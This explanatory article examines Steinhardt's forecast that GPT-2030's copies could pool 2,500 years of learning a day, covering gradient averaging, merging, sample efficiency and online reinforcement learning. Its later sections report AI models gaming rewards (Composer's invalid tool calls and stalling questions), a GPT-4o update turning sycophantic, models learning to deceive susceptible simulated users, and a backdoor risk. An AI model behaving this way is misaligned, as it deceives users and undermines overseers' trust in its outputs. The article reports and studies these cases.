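# Steinhardt's GPT-2030 claim that copies of a model can learn in parallel and share what they learn

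## What did Steinhardt predict, and how did he get 2,500 years of learning in a day?

GPT2030 is a hypothetical language model of the year 2030. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt projected its abilities, speed and computing resources in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which he published on his blog, Bounded Regret, on June 7, 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of his claims was that many copies of GPT2030 could learn at the same time and share what they learned. He estimated that together they would gain 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in one day.

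A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula, that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words; Steinhardt takes a token to be about three quarters of a word. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers in the formula. During training, a computer runs the network on a stretch of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The gradient gives that direction, and each shift is called a weight update. When training ends, the weights are a file that the company that owns it can load onto as many machines as it can afford, and each running instance is called a copy.

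All the copies have the same weights, so a weight update computed from one copy's experience can be applied to all the others. Steinhardt credits this argument to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In the post's example, millions of people talk to ChatGPT, each conversation yields a small update, a central server averages the updates, and every copy receives the result.

### The method and the five forecasts

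Progress in machine learning had surprised Steinhardt before. Minerva, a Google model that solved competition mathematics problems, did better than he and many practised forecasters had expected. He blames a habit that he calls zeroth-order forecasting: people look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which in a fast-moving field comes out too low. His remedy is first-order forecasting, which means measuring how fast something has improved, extending the trend, and then asking what might slow it down or speed it up. For 2030 he extended trends in computing power, training data, test scores and the speed at which models produce text. He arrived at five forecasts:

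- GPT2030 will be superhuman at some specific tasks, including coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly protein engineering.
- It will work at about five times human speed, counted in words per minute, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times.
- Its owner will have enough computing power to run it in many copies, which could do 1.8 million years of work at human speed.
- The copies will share what they learn, at a rate of 2,500 human-equivalent years a day.
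- Developers will train it on more than text and images, perhaps on molecular structures, network traffic or astronomical data.

He presents these as his median estimates. His ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and he warns that they are probably too narrow because he forecast only the main scenario and did not account for developments outside it.

### What a human-equivalent year is

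For the fourth forecast, Steinhardt needed a speed for human thought so that he could convert text into human time. People read about 300 words a minute, speak about 160, and can follow sped-up speech at around 400. He took figures for thought from Korba (2016), who found that it comes in flashes of words, at about 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 if each flash is spelled out as a full sentence. Steinhardt chose 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute because most of the measurements fall between 300 and 400.

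A human-equivalent year is the text that one copy processes in a year at that speed, or 263 million tokens. This assumes 500 tokens a minute for all 8,760 hours of the year, more than four times the hours of a full-time job.

Using the figure of 4,200 words a minute for human thought would divide the number of human-equivalent years by eleven, reducing 2,500 years a day to fewer than 250. Steinhardt also suspected that a word takes more tokens than he allowed, perhaps two instead of one and a third, which would cut the total by another third. The unit is still useful for comparing models. In April 2023 he measured GPT-4 at 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human speed he had assumed, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-3.5-turbo at 1,641. The unit does not measure whether a model learns as much from one of these years as a person learns in a year.

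### The first estimate, from the training computers

According to Steinhardt, how fast the copies learn depends on how many run at once, how quickly they gather data, and how well a model can use that much data in parallel. He expected parallel learning to lose little efficiency as long as the data in each update stays below a limit called the critical batch size. He made two estimates of the number of copies.

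Steinhardt first estimates how many copies of a model a company could run. To train a model, a company has to run a great many copies of it at once, and it can later use the same computers to run the finished model. The computing power used for training therefore gives a minimum for the number of copies.

Steinhardt calculated how much work GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could do with the computation used to train it. Training took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A forward pass, which runs the network once to process one token, takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The training computation is therefore enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes, or 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of work.

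Steinhardt then projected forward to 2030. He had two forecasts of the computing power behind the largest training runs, one about twenty times the other, and took a middle value of 10²⁸ operations, some 33,000 times what GPT-3 used. The amount of work the training computers can do grows only about 180-fold, because the model grows too and each forward pass takes more computation. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing training computation between a bigger model and more data, the size of the model rises with the square root of the computation, and so does the amount of work. He also corrected for GPT-3 being four times larger than the rule recommends, since a model of the recommended size would have needed a quarter of the computation to run. Multiplying 3,400 years by 180 and by 4 gives about 2.5 million years.

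He then lowered the figure because text might run out. He estimated that growth since GPT-3 would be only 8-fold, instead of 180-fold, if good text were a hard limit, but could reach 300-fold if developers made up the shortage with text that models write themselves. He settled on about 100-fold growth and a central estimate of 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

If the training run lasted 1.2 years, which Steinhardt treats as an upper limit, computers that did 1.8 million years of work in that time could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. A shorter run would mean more computers and more copies. Steinhardt rounded the 1.5 million down to one million. In a day, a million copies gain a million days of experience, or 2,740 years, which he rounded to 2,500.

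The 2,500-year figure doesn't depend on the forecast that GPT2030 will work at five times human speed, because 200,000 copies at that speed process as much text as a million copies at human speed.

### Checking the numbers

Steinhardt gives only the round figure of 2,500 years. His inputs imply several others, which show how much that estimate could change.

| Assumption | Copies at human speed | Human-equivalent years per day |
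|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's rounded figure | 1 million | 2,740, which he gives as 2,500 |
| His central estimate, 1.8 million years of work | 1.5 million | 4,100 |
| Low end of his range, 0.4 million years | 330,000 | 900 |
| High end of his range, 10 million years | 8.3 million | 23,000 |
| Central estimate, with the cost of training included | 375,000 | 1,000 |

Steinhardt's range for work also applies to learning, so the middle half of his forecast runs from roughly 900 to 23,000 years of learning a day. The top of that range is about 25 times the bottom, which the single figure of 2,500 doesn't show.

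The last row adds the computation needed for learning, which Steinhardt leaves out. His 1.5 million copies use all the computers just to process text. To learn from a token, the computer has to run a forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training on a token takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, on top of the one that generated it. Using four passes per token instead of one, the computers that trained the model could run only 375,000 copies, and the daily total would fall to about 1,000 years, less than half of what he announced. His estimate could still hold with more computers, since he allows that a company with strong reasons could buy them and run perhaps ten times as many copies.

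Steinhardt's figure of 1.8 million years does not quite follow from his inputs. Multiplying GPT-3's 3,400 years by 100, and then by the correction of four, gives 1.36 million. The difference is small compared with the range of his estimate. Even the lower figure gives 1.1 million copies, enough for the million he needed, before accounting for the compute that training takes.

The claim sounds less exotic when the 2,500 years of learning are measured in tokens. A million copies, each processing 500 tokens a minute, would process 0.72 trillion tokens a day. GPT-3 was trained on about 0.3 trillion (900 billion forward passes, at three per token), so the copies would process about 2.4 times as much each day. GPT2030 would therefore do more than a GPT-3-sized training run every day, with its own recent experience as the text.

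### The second estimate, from users

Steinhardt's other route to a million copies starts from demand rather than training. If a million people are using a model at once, the company needs enough computers to run a million copies. In January 2023 ChatGPT had 13 million users a day. Steinhardt assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, and estimated the total at around 50,000 person-days of text every day. A person-day is what one copy processes in 24 hours at human speed. That is five and a half minutes, or about 2,100 words, per user. A service twenty times as popular, with 250 million or more users a day, would reach one million person-days every day. He thought this plausible, given that Facebook had 2 billion daily users.

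Steinhardt put GPT-4's learning at 125 human-equivalent years a day, a figure that also seems to be based on the 0.05 million person-days. He guessed fewer than 100 years a day for GPT-3. By his numbers, GPT2030 would learn twenty times as fast as GPT-4, the best model of 2023.

Demand has since grown much as he expected, and sooner. His threshold was 250 million daily users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users as of September 29, 2026. Each of them used the service on at least one day of the seven, so it averaged at least 171 million users a day. The average would reach 250 million if weekly users came on about one and a half days a week each, and it would be surprising if they came less often than that. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*,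 but by the same division that guarantees an average of little more than 30 million a day.

Token counts are a better basis for the estimate because they measure text directly. According to Rijo, Google's API, which other companies' software uses to call Google's models, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40 percent in three months. At a human speed of 500 tokens a minute, that equals about 64 million copies. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute on its own API, or more than 30 million copies, at an earlier point when ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users.

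These totals are not counts of GPT2030-style copies, because the traffic is spread over models of different sizes and may well include text that models read, which takes less computation to process than text they write. But even if models wrote only one in fifty of Google's tokens, that text would match the output of more than a million copies. At least at the largest companies, then, models already produce a million copies' worth of text. We can't tell from the traffic how much they learn, because a conversation changes a model's weights only if the company trains on it.

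### What the claim was for

Steinhardt thought parallel learning might be among the most important advantages that models have over people, because it would let them pick up missing skills quickly. Elsewhere in the post, he said he expected GPT2030 to fail at some things that people find easy, and to need outside correction after several human-equivalent days of work. If the model could improve its weights using a day of experience from all its copies, it could overcome such weaknesses before long.

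Steinhardt also worried about misuse, and he relied on the claim most when discussing manipulation. A model talking with a million people at once gains a million hours of experience with humans every hour. That is 114 years, more than anyone gets in a lifetime. He observed that con artists are good at tricking people because they have practised on hundreds of them. GPT2030 could practise on millions, and he thought it might become very good at swaying people one to one, or at writing news articles that shift public opinion.

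## How can copies pool what they learn when people cannot?

Copies can pool what they learn because their weights are identical. One cycle of Steinhardt's scheme has five steps:

1. Every copy loads the same weights.
2. Each copy processes different text, such as a conversation with a different user.
3. Each copy computes a gradient from its text, with one entry for every weight.
4. A central server collects the gradients and averages them, weight by weight.
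5. The server shifts the weights a little in the averaged direction and sends the result to every copy.

If g₁ to g_N are the gradients from N copies, the update is:

new weights = old weights + step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Suppose one weight is 0.50, and three copies compute changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.01 for it. The average is +0.01, so all three continue with 0.51. Because the copies compute their gradients from the same starting weights, the average is exactly what one copy would have computed from all three conversations together, if the conversations were equally long. A million copies that learn this way are mathematically equivalent to one model training on a million conversations at once.

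In this scheme, a copy can learn something and still have the same weights as the others, because no copy changes its own weights after a conversation. Each copy sends in a gradient and keeps its old weights until all the copies receive the new ones. During the conversation, it can still use what the user has told it, because that text is part of the input from which it predicts the next token.

Averaging also dilutes what only a few copies learn. If one copy in a million comes across a certain fact, its gradient makes up a millionth of the average. The update then moves the other copies very slightly towards the fact, and it may take many such updates before any of them can recall it.

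### An early example

Researchers were training networks this way well before chatbots. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes Gorila, a Google DeepMind system in which a hundred copies of a network learned Atari video games by trial and error. Each copy played its own instance of the game, recorded what happened, and computed gradients from samples of that record. It sent the gradients to a parameter server, 31 machines that held the master weights, and regularly fetched the latest weights. Because the copies made some moves at random, they reached different parts of the game and gathered more varied experience than one player would have.

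Gorila beat the same learning method on a single machine in 41 of 49 games. In most games, its hundred copies were only about ten times faster at reaching the level of the single machine, which had taken 12 to 14 days per game. The copies didn't wait for one another, so some gradients reached the server after the weights had changed, and the server discarded any that were too old. Gorila had an easier task than a chatbot would have, since all hundred copies were practising the same game.

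### Hinton's comparison with people

In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton explains why people can't do this. The same weights produce the same behaviour on any digital computer. A brain, however, saves energy by using the physical peculiarities of its own cells, which ties its knowledge to that hardware. Hinton calls such computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Nobody could use another person's connection strengths, even if they could read them out, so a learner has to imitate what a teacher says and does, and Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process".

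Hinton also estimates the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In *Living with Alien Beings* (2026), a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, he said that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Hinton Living with Alien Beings*. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which CEOInterviews transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections share something like a trillion bits when they average their changes. By those figures, an exchange of weights carries about ten billion times as much information as a sentence.

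Hinton's figure varies from talk to talk. The summary of another talk, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and Our Future*, gives a billion bits per exchange, which makes the factor ten million. According to the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, copies share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people. The figure depends mostly on how many weights he assumes, since he counts about one bit per weight.

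However, very little of Hinton's trillion-bit message is new information. A copy computes its gradient from the text and the model's weights, and the server already has the weights, so the gradient can't contain more new information than the text does. At 500 tokens a minute, an hour of chat comes to 30,000 tokens. Each token takes about 17 bits to specify from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the hour contains at most about half a million bits, or one two-millionth of the trillion. The real amount is much lower, because a good model can already predict a lot of the text. The copy could instead send the transcript, which would fit into about 60 kilobytes, and let the server compute the gradient.

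A single copy has only a small advantage over a person. It processes 22,500 words in an hour, while someone listening to speech at 160 words a minute hears 9,600. The large advantage comes from pooling. In that hour a million copies gather up to half a trillion bits, which is close to Hinton's figure, and the next set of weights can draw on all of it. Counting bits also understates the benefit of sharing weights, because a copy that loads new weights can immediately do whatever those weights make possible. A pupil who hears a tennis player describe a serve in a few sentences still needs years of practice.

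Eight billion people together live through about 22 million person-years every day, nearly 9,000 times the 2,500 years in Steinhardt's forecast for GPT2030. But most of that experience stays with whoever had it. People pass some of it on through conversation, teaching and books, and nobody has time to take in more than a tiny part. The experience of GPT2030's copies would all go into one set of weights, and its owner could then run a million copies of the updated model.

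### How much a million copies lose by learning at once

The gradient from a single conversation is noisy because it reflects the quirks of that conversation as well as anything generally useful. Averaging the gradients from many conversations cancels out the quirks. But once the average points clearly in the right direction, more conversations hardly change it, so a million gradients are less than a million times as useful as one.

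Steinhardt expected this loss to be small, because developers routinely use batches in the millions (a batch is the data behind one weight update). He relied on a result from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), by Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that two simple relations describe the trade-off between the number of updates and the amount of data a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

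steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch / critical batch)

Training takes the fewest steps, or weight updates, when batches are enormous, and the least data when they are tiny. The critical batch size is that minimum amount of data divided by that minimum number of steps.

| Batch size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Data, compared with the minimum |
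|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| Fifty times critical | 1.02 times | 51 times |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that cuts the number of steps by almost half but takes five and a half times as much data. Losses are minimal only well below the critical size, not everywhere below it as Steinhardt expects. At the critical size, the model needs twice the minimum data, so 2,500 years of experience would teach it as much as 1,250 years in small batches.

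Language-model developers count batch sizes in tokens, so even a batch size in the millions is small compared with the output of a million copies. At human speed, a million copies produce 500 million tokens a minute, enough to fill a batch of one million tokens in about an eighth of a second. Suppose GPT2030's critical batch size were 10 million tokens. If the copies shared their gradients once a minute, each batch would be fifty times that size and nearly all of the data would go to waste. To stay at the critical size, the server would have to update the weights every 1.2 seconds, or 72,000 times a day. It could also store the text and process it in smaller batches, but it would still have to make those 72,000 updates one after another.

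So the loss depends on how large the critical batch size is. McCandlish and colleagues found that it grows as a model improves, which supports Steinhardt's claim. More recent measurements on language models partly support their finding. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on the size of the model. William Merrill and colleagues, in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), measured it during the training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. They then trained the smaller model with small batches at first and larger ones as the critical size grew, and got a slightly better result with 43 percent fewer updates. Both teams studied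 initial training on a large collection of text, so their results may not apply to learning from live conversations.

### When the copies drift apart

A company could reduce communication between copies by letting each one train alone for thousands of steps and averaging their weights only at the end. Combining separately trained copies is called merging, and it is much less reliable than averaging gradients at every step. After the first separate step, each copy computes its gradients from weights that no other copy has, so a change that helps one copy may harm another.

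In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from merging, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. They divided a set of invented facts among two or four copies of the model, called "writers", and trained each on its own share. Then they averaged the writers' updates and tested how many of the facts the merged model could recall. They repeated the test on real facts with two writers, one trained on the medical facts and the other on the rest.

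| Facts and writers | Recall before merging | After a single merge | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, two writers | 56.1% | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| Invented, four writers | 57.3% | 13.8% | 28.0% |
| Real, two writers | 94.4% | 20.5% | 79.7% |

A single writer that trained on all the invented facts recalled 56.1 percent of them. This suggests the facts were no harder to learn together and that the loss came from learning them separately.

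The last column shows the results of repeated merging. In each round, every writer started from the latest merged model, trained for a third of its budget and produced a new update. The total computation stayed the same. If a merge damaged a writer's facts, the damage caused errors in the next round of training, which could then repair it. More frequent merging sometimes helped a great deal. Four writers of real facts kept 39.6 percent after three rounds and 77.7 percent after six. But two writers of invented facts did no better with six rounds than with three, and eight writers of real facts kept only 27.2 percent after six, with one of the eight losing all of its facts.

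To find the cause, Liu and colleagues gave two writers separate parts of the network, with no weights in common, but recall still fell from 37.0 to 19.2 percent. Each writer's update changed the model's answers to the other writers' questions nearly as much as to its own, because all the invented facts used the same sentence pattern. Training each writer to leave unrelated text alone helped. Two writers of real facts then kept 86.6 percent after a single merge, though four kept only 50.7 percent and eight kept 2.4 percent. The exact percentages may not hold for larger models, particularly because the method lets each weight change only within a narrow range.

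Vision models show the same interference. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) took eight models that had specialised in different tasks from the same starting weights. One read house numbers in photographs with 97.6 percent accuracy, but this fell to 41.0 percent when they added the other seven models' updates at full strength. They then retrained each of the seven to behave like the original model on tasks other than its own. Adding the retrained models' updates left the house-number model with 94.9 percent accuracy. The retraining required sample inputs from all the other tasks, so the researchers had to know in advance what the models would be combined with.

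In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), averaging the weights of several specialists gave the combined model 74 percent of one specialist's gain in business understanding. It gave the model about a third of the gains in instruction following, perception and domain reasoning, and made it worse than before at general reasoning and agentic business tasks. The paper therefore uses averaging only as a starting point, after which the specialists teach the combined model by correcting its answers. This is close to how Hinton says people have to share what they know, by teaching one another. Once copies have become different enough, they have to do the same and lose much of their advantage over people.

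Whether copies can still be combined well depends on how long they train alone, and on what. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on one kind of data at a time and found that the longer a model stayed with one kind, the more it tended to lose on the others. Keeping only part of each change often gave a better model overall. Blending the weights from before and after training still worked well after long fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. It failed badly between a general Qwen2.5 model and its coding version, which had gone through far more additional training. The kind of change also matters. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered models' scores on earlier abilities by 30 to 40 points, and that keeping updates away from the dominant directions in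 the weights prevented most of the loss.

A commenter on an online forum objected that Steinhardt's claim holds only if separately fine-tuned updates can be combined, and believed that they can't. The commenter added that if a company ran many specialised models, their weights would no longer be identical and an update for one wouldn't suit the rest. Someone replied that one large model might do just as well as many specialists, and that specialists could share updates anyway.

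The experiments support the objection for models that have trained separately, and they count against the idea that specialists can freely share updates. But Steinhardt's scheme needs only one general model, rather than specialists. Its copies send in their gradients, or just their transcripts, before any of them changes its own weights.

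## How much does a model gain from the experience of its copies?

One reader of Steinhardt's post objected that "human-equivalent years" are misleading because people and chatbots spend their time differently. Someone who is learning looks for gaps and blind spots in their knowledge, connects pieces that used to be separate, and may follow one question for years. A chatbot answers whatever users ask, and users mostly ask about things they expect it to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest. The reader thought the model might become frighteningly good at some topics and stay poor at others, and that a count of human years wouldn't help anyone guess which.

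Steinhardt told readers to think of GPT2030 as a sped-up worker with an unfamiliar mix of skills, not as a sped-up human. He also expected parallel learning to fill in any missing skills, but copies can't learn those skills from conversations if users avoid the model's weak points.

A company could partly solve the problem by setting some copies to explore, much as Gorila's Atari players made some of their moves at random. The length of the experience is harder to fix. A million copies running for a day gain a million days of experience, but none of that experience covers more than one day, so it leaves out the second week of a project and the sales figures that show whether a business plan was any good. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, makes a similar point in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A thousand copies can practise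 adding a missing feature to identical versions of a program, but they can't practise winning an election that way, because the result takes months to arrive and nobody can rerun the campaign with one decision changed.

### How much data a model needs

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, had very low sample efficiency. OpenAI reported that the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, over ten months, by the time it beat the world champions in April 2019. A professional with 20,000 hours of practice has the equivalent of 2.3 years of nonstop play, so OpenAI Five needed about 20,000 times as much experience.

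If GPT2030 learned that inefficiently, its 2,500 years of experience a day would teach it about as much as a professional learns from 1,100 hours of practice. That is still more than half a working year of practice each day, so poor sample efficiency doesn't by itself refute Steinhardt's claim.

The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI Five, which started from random weights, while people come to a new game already knowing what ladders and enemies are. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018) found that disguising such objects in a simple game increased the time players took to finish from under two minutes to more than twenty.

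In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates how much more language models train on than people take in. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. By this count, one of Steinhardt's human-equivalent years, at 263 million tokens, contains more language than a person's upbringing, and a million copies would process about 3,600 upbringings' worth a day. If models learn from use as inefficiently as they do in their initial training, dividing by that ratio makes a day's processing equivalent to between three and a half weeks and sixteen months of one person's exposure to language.

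Researchers disagree about whether the gap is closing. Patel sees no clear progress in how efficiently models learn during training. In his view, developers have mostly improved the data, in part by paying hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading guides. He also doubts that bigger models will solve the problem, and bases this on the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token):

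loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so it could reach the same loss with less data. Compared with a model that has the recommended balance of size and data, it would need less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A tenfold reduction would still leave a gap of 5,000 or more, down from 50,000 or more.

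A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay replied that loss is the wrong measure, since people would do badly at predicting the next token. Models can also learn quickly once they have good foundations. Given one example of an unfamiliar notation in its input, a model can often use it correctly. Some systems also learn quickly by practising in their own simulations. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, runs many simulated moves for each real one. It beat the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, although it did badly at some games where rewards are rare. If language models used the same method to learn from as little experience as people need, each copy would need more computation to learn, and the same computers could support fewer copies.

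Low sample efficiency matters less for a developer than for a person, because the developer trains the model once and uses what it learned in billions of sessions. The amount of feedback in the experience matters more for parallel learning. If the only feedback on a long problem is whether the model succeeded, the model gets at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. At that rate, the 0.72 trillion tokens that a million copies produce in a day would yield less than 9 megabytes of feedback.

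### Two models that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already does something close to what Steinhardt describes. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and its Composer model carries out whole coding tasks. Cursor trains both by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The figures for Tab come from *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), and those for Composer come from *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026).

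| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | More than 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per cycle |
| Time per cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Cycles per day | 12 to 16 | About 5 |
| Measured change | 28% higher accept rate, 21% fewer suggestions | Edits that users kept: +2.28%; dissatisfied follow-ups: −3.13%; response time: −10.3% |

Tab's reward depends on whether the programmer accepts a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25 percent likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

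0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its score will show nothing when p is lower.

The gains in the table fit this incentive closely. Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and its accept rate rose 28 percent, so users accepted about 1 percent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Tab therefore mainly learned when to show nothing, even with hundreds of millions of requests a day to learn from. That is useful to a programmer who is tired of interruptions, but it is much narrower than what a person learns from years of programming.

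Composer's task is broader. In each cycle, Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new version through a set of coding tests and releases it if the results haven't got significantly worse. A billion tokens is about 3.8 human-equivalent years. If each cycle uses two to ten billion tokens, Composer gets roughly 40 to 180 years of experience a day, about the rate that Steinhardt guessed for GPT-4. The measured improvements of 2 to 3 percent look small beside that, but they came from testing one version of a model that was already good, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced them.

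The number of cycles limits learning, however many copies there are. A million copies can try a million things at once, but what they should try next depends on how those attempts went. With a five-hour cycle, Composer can act on the results only about five times a day, while someone practising a tennis serve can adjust after every ball. Cursor could make more updates from each batch of data, but the later updates would use data from an older version of the model. Jackson and colleagues try to avoid this because it makes training harder and can reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as models take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

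### What a model learns when the reward is wrong

A flaw in the reward can teach every copy the same bad habit. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases, one of which involves Composer, a model that reads files and runs programs through commands called tool calls. Cursor at first threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

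In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some clarifying questions are helpful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

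Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for models to get away with this among real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. That is plausible for programming, where bad code eventually fails, but less convincing when the user enjoys the bad behaviour.

OpenAI had that problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

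This partly supports Steinhardt's worry that a model could learn manipulation from millions of conversations. OpenAI hadn't intended to make the model flatter people, but users' ratings pushed it in that direction. However, this was a single update rather than continuous learning, and users spotted the flattery within days, so it was far less skilled than a con artist's manipulation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show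 how well the same tricks would work on people.

### Why general assistants rely on notes

Cursor's approach is unusual. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most developers trained on fixed collections of data and released a new model every few months. General assistants still worked much like this in 2026. A developer may train its next model on past conversations or ratings, but the weights of the copies already in use don't change from day to day. According to Patel, every successful product that learns online has had to learn the same thing from millions of users, as Tab does. None had learned different things for different users, because a single session doesn't contain enough data for that.

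Models learn much faster within a session than in training, because they can keep the whole conversation in working memory. Patel compares the two kinds of learning in Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights. It stores about 320 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, which is 35 million times the 0.075 bits of weight capacity it has for each token of its training data. But after about 440,000 tokens, or less than fifteen hours at human speed, the working memory would take up more space than the model itself.

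Assistants carry experience between sessions mostly as written notes and summaries. A company could give the same notes to every copy at once, without the interference that comes from merging weights, and people can read the notes and delete mistakes. Notes work well for facts, such as where a company keeps its files.

Patel thinks written notes fail to pass on skills. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves notes for the next, and he doubts that any set of notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt. Summaries also leave things out. In an earlier essay, he described how the coding assistant Claude Code would undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary didn't include the reason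 for it. Copies that rely on notes are closer to people teaching each other, which Hinton describes as slow, although a copy can read far faster than a person.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release without losing earlier abilities, would avoid this. The main technical obstacle is forgetting, which Chavan and colleagues measured. Patel favours on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the developer trains the model to make the same predictions without the transcript that it makes when the transcript is present. The update should then keep the useful lessons and leave out most of the rest, so it should overwrite less of the model's other knowledge.

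Privacy is a reason for caution even if the method works. If a model were updated on one company's work, every other user would get the updated model, which might reproduce something confidential. Notes are easier to keep within one account. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to customers who let them train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse.

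Frequent updates also make safety testing harder. Cursor fits its coding tests into the five-hour cycle, but a general assistant would need much broader checks, and by the time a week-long test finished, users would have a newer version. Patel therefore suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of one round of checks before release. He also warns that users could plant a hidden instruction, called a backdoor, in the shared model. Averaging would dilute one user's attempt, but it may protect less well against an instruction tied to a rare phrase, because hardly any other conversations would contain that phrase and counteract the change.

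### Could pooled experience produce a superintelligence?

Patel made a stronger version of Steinhardt's claim in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He argued that once models can learn on the job as people do, copies working throughout the economy could combine what they learn, so that one model would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a model might quickly become a superintelligence even without improvements to its algorithms. But he gave even odds that by 2032 models would learn on the job as well as people do, for any white-collar work.

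Others expected it sooner. One contributor to the forecast scenario AI 2027 told Patel that 2028 was more likely, because AI systems would speed up the research. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still wrote about continual learning as something to come.

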